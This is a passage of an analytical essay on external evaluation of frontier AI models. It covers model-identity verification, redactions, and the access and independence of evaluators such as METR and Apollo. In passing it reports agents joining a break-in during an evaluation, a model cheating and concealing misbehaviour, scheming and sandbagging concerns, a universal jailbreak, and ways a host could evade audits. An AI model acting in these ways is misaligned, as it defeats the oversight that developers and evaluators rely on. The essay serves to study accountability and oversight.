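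OpenAI was more open about the scope of its testing when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The product had a fast model, a reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that chose between them. The *GPT-5 System Card* states that it focuses primarily on two of these, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, and puts evaluations of the others in an appendix. The risk is more that readers will misquote the card than that OpenAI hid a difference between what it tested and what it released. Someone who writes that "GPT-5" achieved a score from the card is attributing one model's result to a product that contains several.

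In 2026 the differences between the tested and released systems have mostly concerned safeguards. In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card reported some results on disallowed content that exclude the benefit of safety measures beyond the model's own training, so the public product may do better than those scores. The difference was more serious for GPT-5.5, later in the year, because AISI found a universal jailbreak for safeguards that OpenAI had since changed and had no such finding for the new ones. Readers can avoid applying the result to the new safeguards only because OpenAI disclosed this in the system card.

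Mismatches also arise after release, when other companies host an open-weight model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on identifying models from their outputs, cites an earlier audit by Gao and colleagues in which a third of the Llama endpoints they checked (the addresses through which companies serve the model) deviated from the reference weights. A deviation doesn't prove that the host meant to cheat. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, list saving money among the possible motives, but a host might also redirect requests when a model is overloaded. In either case, a customer who chose the model for its safety results may be using a system to which those results don't apply.

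### Is the final checkpoint the right one to test?

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that this is insufficient for three reasons. First, some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, often long before release, for example if a misaligned model tries to poison its successor's training. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, as on the model. Third, models may recognize that they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

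Apollo's main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intruders were OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR's investigation found that about 700 of them joined the attack. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this because the incident arose much earlier in development. Apollo is right about the timing, but the incident is better evidence for watching how models behave inside the company than for testing earlier checkpoints. An outsider with an intermediate checkpoint and a fixed set of questions might have missed it too.

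The argument for looking at earlier checkpoints comes from Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), published in July. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo reasons that a scheming checkpoint escapes detection only if two conditions both hold:

- The model chooses its moments well enough to avoid visibly bad behaviour while the developer has effective oversight.
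- Its reasoning is too obscure for anyone to work out how it would have acted in other circumstances.

Both conditions might hold at the end of training but not in the middle. A half-trained model might write openly about gaming its training, and later training might remove the writing but not the goal. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test intermediate checkpoints, inspect training data and review the developer's decisions during the run. The decisions matter because a developer who sees alarming reasoning may respond by training on nicer-looking examples. Each repair can be sensible, but after enough of them the process becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its reasoning. A clean final checkpoint then no longer shows whether the developer removed the problem or only its visible signs.

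Apollo says that it is "very uncertain" whether scheming is substantially easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen schemers emerge in the wild. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the answer.

Testing at release has advantages. The final checkpoint is the one people will use, and a fault that appears during training and disappears for good is of little concern to a patient. Misuse by outsiders mostly begins when they get access. The evaluator's biology test of Alder concerned what strangers could do with published weights. A laboratory can't recall weights once people have copied them, so the weeks before release are its last chance to act on a bad result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model approaches a capability threshold or the developer introduces novel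 safeguards. Apollo itself observes that outside testing before release went from uncertain to largely standard in two years.

The main practical drawback is that testing delays the release, because evaluators need a final or near-final checkpoint. An assessment of the training run can take place during training. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, goes further in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026): "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". That is true of harm that starts inside a laboratory, but too broad a claim about misuse by the public.

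A test at release can support the claim "this model refused these requests", but "no model at this company tried to undermine its monitoring this year" requires evidence from inside the company over time. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment for that purpose, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced one attempt at this in November. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, checking whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls during training, evaluation and internal use.

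### Tying a report to weights or to a live service

A label such as "Alder, February" identifies the tested checkpoint reliably only if someone has kept accurate records. A cryptographic hash is more reliable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. With a sound function, nobody can in practice construct a second file that gives the same string. If the evaluator had published the hash of the February file, the software company could have hashed its own download in June and compared the two, to check that the released checkpoint was the tested one without relying on the laboratory's word.

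This works only if the evaluator holds the file. An evaluator who reaches the model through the laboratory's servers can only record a hash that the laboratory supplies, so the claim again depends on the laboratory's word. Storing the same weights at lower numerical precision, known as quantisation, changes the hash even if the answers barely change, so the comparison fails. Alder-Clinic would also fail, and should, because fine-tuning can change the behaviour that the evaluator tested. The evaluator can hash the system prompt, harness code and filter settings in the same way.

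A digital signature also identifies who signed the file. The laboratory signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature belongs to that file. The hospital could then tell the laboratory's Alder from an altered copy on a download site.

Customers of a live service never see the model file, and the simplest check, asking the model what it is, works badly. Cai and colleagues found that models typically gave a family name and a developer but could not reliably state their size or precision. Adding a system prompt that identified the models as Meta's LLaMA made identification much less accurate. They also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantised copy, using 10,000 outputs from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, which is about chance. In earlier research, the same kind of classifier had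 distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, so the method can detect when a provider substitutes a different model, but not when it substitutes a quantised copy.

In a statistical test, the auditor sends many prompts to both the service and a trusted copy of the model, then measures how far the two sets of answers differ. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor repeatedly shuffles answers between the two sets and measures again. Cai and colleagues set this test to wrongly flag an honest provider 5% of the time. On smaller models, it detected quantised substitutes less than 20% of the time. The rate was usually close to 5%, so the test was often no more likely to flag a substitute than the real model.

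Later methods do better. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it among several from the reference model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so an uneven spread of ranks over many prompts is evidence of a substitution. The test detected a 4-bit copy of Google's Gemma model with more statistical power than the alternatives. *One Token Is Enough* describes a cheaper test that needs only one-token answers. When asked for a random number, language models choose some numbers more often than others, and this bias differs between models, so the pattern of answers can serve as a fingerprint.

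A determined provider can still evade tests like these. It can recognise likely audit questions and send only those to the genuine model, or mix in a small share of answers from a substitute. Access to log probabilities, the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens, makes checking easier, but in March 2025 four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed did not provide them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes outside auditors as usually having even less access, with a fixed interface and no control over sampling or internal logs. For closed models, the auditor also has no trusted copy to compare against. The evaluator can save a large sample of answers during the evaluation to use for comparison instead. Brundage and colleagues propose using such statistical signatures to check that the audited model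 is the deployed one.

Proofs of inference aim to show which model produced an answer, so that customers don't have to guess. In one approach, the provider runs the model inside secure hardware, which measures the code and weights it loads and signs the measurement. In the other, the provider supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a customer verify that an answer came from particular weights without seeing them. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware more promising because zero-knowledge proofs require a lot of extra computation for large models, but secure hardware only helps if providers choose to adopt it.

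| Method | What a successful check establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | This file is identical to the one the evaluator hashed | How the model behaves, and whether a service runs it |
| Signature | The holder of this key signed this exact file | Whether the file is safe, and whether someone stole the key |
| Statistical test | No difference appeared on the sampled prompts | Small differences, other prompts, evasion |
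| Secure hardware | The hardware loaded this code and these weights | Flaws in the hardware, and any component outside it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | This answer came from these weights and this input | Filters, routing or tools that the proof doesn't cover |

These methods show only whether a test result is about the system in question. They don't make the test more thorough or its result more favourable.

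### When a conclusion should lapse

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that evaluators' focus has shifted from how good a model is to whether people can trust a system to behave as intended while it changes. A report can help by listing its validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for its conclusion to hold. Brundage and colleagues want each certification to state the model version, safety configuration and deployment pathway it is based on, and to define what counts as a material change. They acknowledge that the field hasn't agreed on that definition.

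AISI suggests retesting after changes to the system, such as new tools, fine-tuning for a specialised field, or a longer context window, which lets the model take in more text at once. It also suggests retesting when an outside group releases software that draws new capabilities out of existing models.

Which later changes affect a result depends on the claim. "This checkpoint can do X" stays true as long as the file exists, and a new filter doesn't affect it. "This checkpoint can't do X" can become false without any change to the file, if someone publishes a better harness. A claim about how often the assistant misses emergencies is more fragile than either, since a new sentence in the system prompt could change the rate.

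People who rely on a conclusion often can't easily tell when it no longer holds. In the Alder case, the laboratory knows when it issues a new checkpoint, the software company knows when it edits the prompt, and the hospital knows when it connects a tool. Each needs to tell the others. Nobody in the chain has the job of watching for better harnesses, so the report should name someone to do it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to warn auditors of upcoming changes, and auditors to avoid overreacting to minor ones.

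A fixed expiry date works even if nobody notices that the system has changed, but it is crude. If a certificate lasts a year and a material change comes on a random day, the outdated conclusion will circulate for six months on average. A system that hasn't changed loses its certificate just because the year is up. A trigger, which ends or suspends the conclusion when a stated event occurs, is faster and fairer. But it fails without any outward sign if nobody sees the event, or if only the company sees it and would rather keep its certificate.

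It makes sense to use both triggers and an expiry date, because the expiry date limits how long a missed trigger can do damage. The right interval depends on how fast the thing being assessed changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they occur, and monitoring configuration and live behaviour automatically. They cite aviation as a precedent for triggers, since an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if it changes in ways that mean it no longer meets the requirements. AI companies may update their systems much more often than aviation organisations make such changes, and some changes in behaviour emerge too gradually to activate a trigger.

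For the biology test, the evaluator could have written: "This result applies to the weights file with the hash given below, used without tools. It expires on 31 August 2026, or earlier if anyone alters the weights or adds a tool." The result would then have stopped applying to the software company's product in June, when the company fine-tuned the model. Even if the hospital had never heard about the fine-tuning, it would have known from the date that the result had expired by September.

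## What did the evaluator check, and what did it take on the developer's word?

A representation is a statement from the assessed company that the evaluator accepts as evidence without independently confirming it, such as the company's own hash for a model file. Evaluators can't avoid representations altogether, because an outside group can't reconstruct how a company trained a model, and the model's answers reveal little about its training.

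METR's published reviews are a useful record of the practice because METR usually states what the company gave it and who could change the text. METR's access grew a great deal between August 2025 and November 2026, but readers did not always see more.

### Questions only OpenAI could answer

METR's August 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 combined tests with a set of questions for OpenAI, which METR called an assurance checklist. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the capability and monitoring results were not misleading.

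Training can teach a model to stop writing about a plan without giving up the plan. A finding about sandbagging that is based on the model's written reasoning therefore depends on how the company trained the model. If the company's account of the training is wrong, the finding can be wrong even if the evaluator made no mistakes.

Readers of the GPT-5 report can't judge how strong OpenAI's answers were. On the forum LessWrong, METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted: details and specific language of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato said none of this affected the conclusions. He may well be right, but exact wording matters more for a developer's assurance than for a test score. For example, a company that says "We are not aware of any training against the model's reasoning"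 instead of "We did not train against the model's reasoning" is vouching only for what the person answering knew, not for everything the company did.

### Reviews of the company's argument

In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. METR then followed up on the arguments and obtained more non-public evidence, some in writing and some in conversation.

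METR (2025) found that Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions "on balance", and that the public version accurately indicated where redactions had been made. Readers can't check this themselves, because a blacked-out paragraph could hide a trade secret or an embarrassing exception. A reviewer who has read the paragraph can tell them which. But by comparing the two versions, a reviewer can only find what Anthropic removed from the public one, not a problem that Anthropic never wrote down.

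Both the report and the review went through several revisions. This probably improved the report, but it also makes the final review harder to interpret, because a reviewer has less to criticise once the company has fixed the faults. METR (2026) handled this problem well when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. It published one review of the version dated 11 February and another of the version dated 3 March, each with an appendix on how the two reviews differed, so readers could see what METR thought before the revision.

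For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic again supplied an unredacted report and other materials, and METR again reviewed both the redactions and the argument. METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

A review that METR published in May shows that a bare verdict can mislead. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

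METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field. A newspaper could accurately report this agreement, but most readers would wrongly conclude that METR had endorsed Anthropic's reasoning.

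Anthropic's report depended substantially on internal test suites, monitoring and the survey, none of which the public could see in full. In the updated version of its review, METR (2026) stated that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. A document with no redactions may still be incomplete, because its author can leave out sensitive material from the start.

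### A veto that nobody used

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the team would check only for confidential information, and METR reported that the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

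METR's view of the risk also depended on what OpenAI told it. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal use of the model extensively, sharing incidents, and not training against the chain of thought. But METR could only consider the incidents that OpenAI had both noticed and shared. METR also said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that checking for this requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

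Anthropic had even more formal control over a review that METR published on 20 October. It could veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the company's August report. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR therefore judged whether the argument held up, using the evidence that Anthropic supplied about its models and safeguards.

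Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can therefore see the whole review but not all the evidence behind it. "No redactions" describes the reviewers' text, and the company may still have redacted the document they reviewed.

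Anthropic could have blocked such a critical review and didn't, which counts in its favour but is evidence about that review only. Suppose a company agrees to ten reviews and blocks the three harshest. Each of the other seven can truthfully carry a note that the company removed nothing, but the published reviews will still make the company look safer than it is. Nothing suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI has done this to METR. Readers could check more easily if evaluators publicly listed all their engagements, including any that ended without a report. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes some of the information such a list would need, since it labels each past assessment as a partnership or as work without company involvement.

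### More access, and more that readers can't see

METR had much deeper access for its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with its researchers between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

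The assessment with the most access involved no direct testing of the newest models. This made sense because METR wanted to know how fast a company's research was moving, which nobody can learn by questioning a model. "High access" therefore describes how much of the company's information METR saw. The evidence itself still came from Anthropic, which ran the benchmarks, kept the records and employed the people METR interviewed.

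Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. On the day of publication, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That sentence left out the range, the restriction to well-specified tasks and the fact that the team was not unanimous.

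METR's access let it correct an impression that no outsider could have corrected. In its public report in August, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. A speed-up of 1.2 would also be less than twofold, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

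METR published a companion review the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In response, METR included a table of the important evidence, showing which items it could and could not discuss. Together, the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to the conclusions. But METR says some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to withhold.

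Readers can follow the public part of the argument in some detail. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, and found that since October 2025 scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR also reports informal polls, which it treated as very loose evidence, in which staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average at their own work.

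METR reported that it had observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop research from accelerating further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anyone forecasting the next year of progress needs this analysis at least as much as the benchmark trend.

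The table helps readers see how much is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about it. Another competent team might have read the same evidence differently, which would be unlikely if it were a single unambiguous number. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

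### Why developers redact

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

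Anthropic has a stronger reason to withhold its methods than the usual appeal to trade secrets. Many people worry about METR's finding because faster AI research leaves less time to make the systems safe, and publishing the methods could speed up everyone else's research. Anthropic also says that some safety information would help malicious actors. For example, an attacker could use a full account of how to defeat a safeguard until the company fixes the safeguard.

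METR has defended confidentiality too. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details in confidence, and very reasonable for them to check a report for accidental disclosures. A company that expected everything it shared to become public would share less, so the evaluator would know less. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in the November assessment but accepts them if the alternative was no report.

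The same fact can be both commercially sensitive and awkward for the company. Evidence that Anthropic's research is accelerating quickly would interest a competitor, but it would also suggest that Anthropic is close to a threshold in its own safety policy. If the company decides what to redact, an outsider can't tell which consideration mattered more. Someone with no stake in the answer could read the redacted and full versions and judge the redactions, or a public body could demand the full text. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to do the latter by subpoenaing Anthropic.

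### What the two companies agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators more access than they had before, but on different terms.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, with other organisations on lesser terms | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | "Employee-like" for the METR team | Limited to a scope agreed with each organisation |
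| Duration | Ongoing, under a commitment made in September | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | The organisations publish independently |
| Company's control over the text | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish than it gives METR, so a reader who sees that an "independent evaluator" assessed an Anthropic model still needs to know which one. Anthropic's promise of narrow redactions is also untested. METR began its November assessment before Anthropic announced these terms, and that assessment shows how much evidence a company can remove while still letting the evaluator state its conclusions.

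NPR reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access and that the company's pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it, but concludes that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI has at least written down protocols for matters that informal arrangements tend to leave vague, including how the parties resolve disputes and how evaluators disclose conflicts of interest.

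Apollo's six-person team will spend four months studying whether models subvert controls and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. The team may learn more from this narrow scope than from reviewing the whole company, but readers will need to keep the scope in mind when the results appear. For instance, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations and how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. If Transluce finds that those evaluations are good, that won't show that the models are honest.

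### The right to describe one's own limits

An evaluator that can't see something should be able to say so. Apollo Research uses "meta-transparency" to mean the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, and describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot.

Suppose an evaluator asks a company for logs of how its staff use a model internally, and the company refuses. Under an ordinary non-disclosure agreement, the refusal itself may be confidential. The evaluator then writes an accurate report on the evidence it did get, and readers assume it would have mentioned any important gap. With a right to meta-transparency, the evaluator can write that it asked for the logs and did not receive them, though the logs themselves stay secret.

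METR obtained a version of this right from Anthropic for its November assessment. It could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Such notices can reassure readers as well as warn them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers can therefore tell that this report includes most of the evidence that mattered and that the November assessment does not.

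Each evaluator has so far had to negotiate these rights for itself, usually with a company that can choose someone else. The AI Evaluator Forum, a consortium of third-party evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. An evaluator can cite the standard when a company asks it to give up a right in exchange for access. The standard will have less effect if companies can easily hire evaluators who ignore it.

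### Does disclosing dependence cure it?

METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it discloses that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

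In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No" and cites these disclosures as evidence. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. Free tokens are worth money, since tokens are the main product the companies sell. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The money for that programme came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and could end the arrangement at any time.

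Gyges is right that disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest. Readers learn from it that they should be cautious, but not how far to adjust a conclusion, and most of them couldn't work that out. An evaluator might even feel freer to go easy on a company after disclosing the conflict.

The argument about authority is the most convincing. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September, he cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But Anthropic can ask METR to leave, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR made a similar point when it told readers not to treat its Sol evaluation as formal oversight, so METR and its critic differ little on what METR can enforce.

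The argument about friendships and funding is harder to assess because such ties would tend to make METR lenient, but its reviews have often been severe. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, and in November it suggested that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold. That doesn't prove METR is unbiased, because a reviewer with no ties might have been even harsher. But if the ties do make METR gentler, its criticisms are more likely to be too mild than too strong. A cautious reader can therefore trust METR's criticisms of a company more than its reassurances.

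Even if an evaluator is fully independent and has complete access, readers can't see the evidence unless the evaluator publishes it. If a trusted stranger spends six months inside Anthropic and reports that the risk is low, the public learns only the stranger's opinion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, therefore asks evaluators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

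Cotra accepts that readers will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks that, as far as possible, they shouldn't have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence would let other scientists tell a good investigation from a poor one, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. It would also let companies learn from one another's safety work, since social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share such details privately.

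Cotra also has doubts about asking evaluators to verify what companies say about loss of control, because most of those claims are currently too general to confirm or refute. She thinks evaluators are needed more to investigate open questions and produce new evidence. An evaluator who starts from a question can look for evidence the company never offered, instead of having to decide how much of the company's account to accept.

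Cotra's example of this approach is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR published its methods in an appendix but not its prompts or code, and Cotra believes a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as the investigators can. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR published the November assessment, whose readers are much less able to interpret its findings for themselves.

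## How do auditors word their confidence and their reliance on others' work?

Readers of company accounts rely on auditors whose evidence they can't see, so financial auditors state their conclusions in fixed phrases. A trained reader can tell from the wording roughly how much work an auditor did and whether anything hindered it. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets this wording for much of the world. Its *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013), usually called ISAE 3000, is the standard most relevant to AI because it covers claims about subjects other than financial accounts, such as whether a company has complied with a law.

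Auditors who use ISAE 3000 check a claim against criteria, which are the benchmarks for judging the subject. Suppose the hospital in the Alder case writes a standard for handling emergencies. It lists the symptoms that count as an emergency, explains how clinicians should judge the assistant's answers, and allows the assistant to miss at most 2% of emergencies. The software company states that Alder-Clinic met this standard in September, and an auditor checks the statement.

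### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and none

Reasonable assurance is the higher of the two levels of assurance in ISAE 3000, and the auditor expresses it as a positive opinion: "In our opinion, Alder-Clinic met the hospital's emergency standard in September, in all material respects." An error is material if it could affect a reader's decision. Even reasonable assurance isn't a guarantee, because auditors test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

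For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and gives a negative conclusion: "From this work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Alder-Clinic missed the standard." The auditor might read fewer conversations, or question the company's staff instead of testing its controls.

An auditor who had barely looked could honestly write the same sentence. The IAASB therefore requires auditors to plan enough work to meaningfully increase readers' confidence. They must also summarise that work and state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable-assurance engagement. If they find signs of a material error, they must keep investigating until they can either dismiss the error as unlikely or confirm it.

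Limited assurance ranges from slightly more than trivial to just short of reasonable, so readers learn more from the report's summary of the work than from the label. The IAASB says auditors usually can't put a number on the level of assurance, so "reasonable" doesn't mean 95% certain.

Some reports give no assurance. Under the IAASB's *Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* (2020), the practitioner carries out procedures agreed with the client and reports the factual results. In the hospital case, the report might read: "We gave Alder-Clinic the hospital's 300 descriptions of emergencies. It recommended urgent care for 297 of them."

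Readers have to draw their own conclusion from this and can easily get it wrong. Three failures in 300 is 1%, which is below the hospital's limit, but the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.6%, so the result doesn't establish that Alder-Clinic meets the standard. An auditor giving assurance would have to decide whether 300 descriptions were enough, but a practitioner carrying out agreed procedures doesn't. The IAASB does require practitioners to turn down an engagement if they know that the procedures don't suit its purpose. The practitioner may not have to be independent of the client either, and the terms of the engagement must state whether they do.

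Many published AI evaluations are closer to agreed-upon procedures than to assurance, because the evaluator runs a set of tests and reports the scores. The findings in an agreed-upon procedures report must be objectively verifiable, so the biology test of Alder would only partly qualify. Anyone can count refusals, but deciding that an answer was wrong took biologists' judgement. For the grades to qualify, the evaluator would need a marking scheme precise enough for other biologists to reach the same ones.

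### When the auditor can't give a clean conclusion

Auditors modify their conclusion if they find a material error or can't get enough evidence. The wording depends on whether the problem is pervasive, which usually means it affects many parts of the subject or a large share of it.

| Problem | Confined to one part | Pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a material error | Qualified: "Except for overdoses, where it missed 6% of cases, Alder-Clinic met the standard." | Adverse: "Alder-Clinic did not meet the standard." |
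| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified: "Except for the possible effects of the missing weekend logs, Alder-Clinic met the standard." | Disclaimer: "We received no logs, so we express no conclusion." |

Auditors call a lack of evidence a scope limitation. It can lead to a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer, or the auditor may withdraw. It can't justify an adverse conclusion on its own, because an auditor needs evidence to call a claim wrong. An auditor who finds a serious error and also lacks evidence elsewhere has to describe both, so a company can't use missing records to keep a known error out of the report.

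IAASB doesn't count every refusal as a scope limitation. If the software company won't supply its logs but the hospital has complete copies, the auditor can use those instead. Limitations can also arise from accidents, such as lost files, or from timing. For example, an auditor hired after a training run ends can't observe it, which is one reason Apollo wants outsiders present earlier.

Two further rules would be useful in AI work. If an auditor expects a client's restrictions to force it to disclaim a conclusion, it can't accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. An auditor also can't switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because it couldn't get enough evidence for reasonable assurance. Otherwise a company could withhold its logs and still get a clean conclusion, though a more weakly worded one. METR, which doesn't work under these rules, has sometimes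 given its best guess about a risk when it found a company's evidence inadequate.

### Suppliers and customers

An audit of the software company also involves other companies, because Alder-Clinic runs on rented servers and its model was originally the laboratory's. SOC 2 reports have standard wording for such dependence. In a SOC 2 examination, accountants assess a service company's controls, which are its procedures for preventing or catching problems. One control might be a rule about who can change Alder-Clinic's filter settings.

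The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022) reproduces the international standard for similar reports on controls that affect customers' accounts. It defines two ways of dealing with a supplier, both of which SOC 2 also uses:

- **Carve-out method.** The company describes what the supplier does for it, but the description and the audit leave out the supplier's own controls.
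- **Inclusive method.** The description includes the supplier's relevant controls, and the auditor examines them too.

Even with a carve-out, the audit covers how the company monitors its supplier, which may involve reading the supplier's own audit report. The company must also describe the types of controls it expects the supplier to have, as the accounting firm Schneider Downs explains in *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*.

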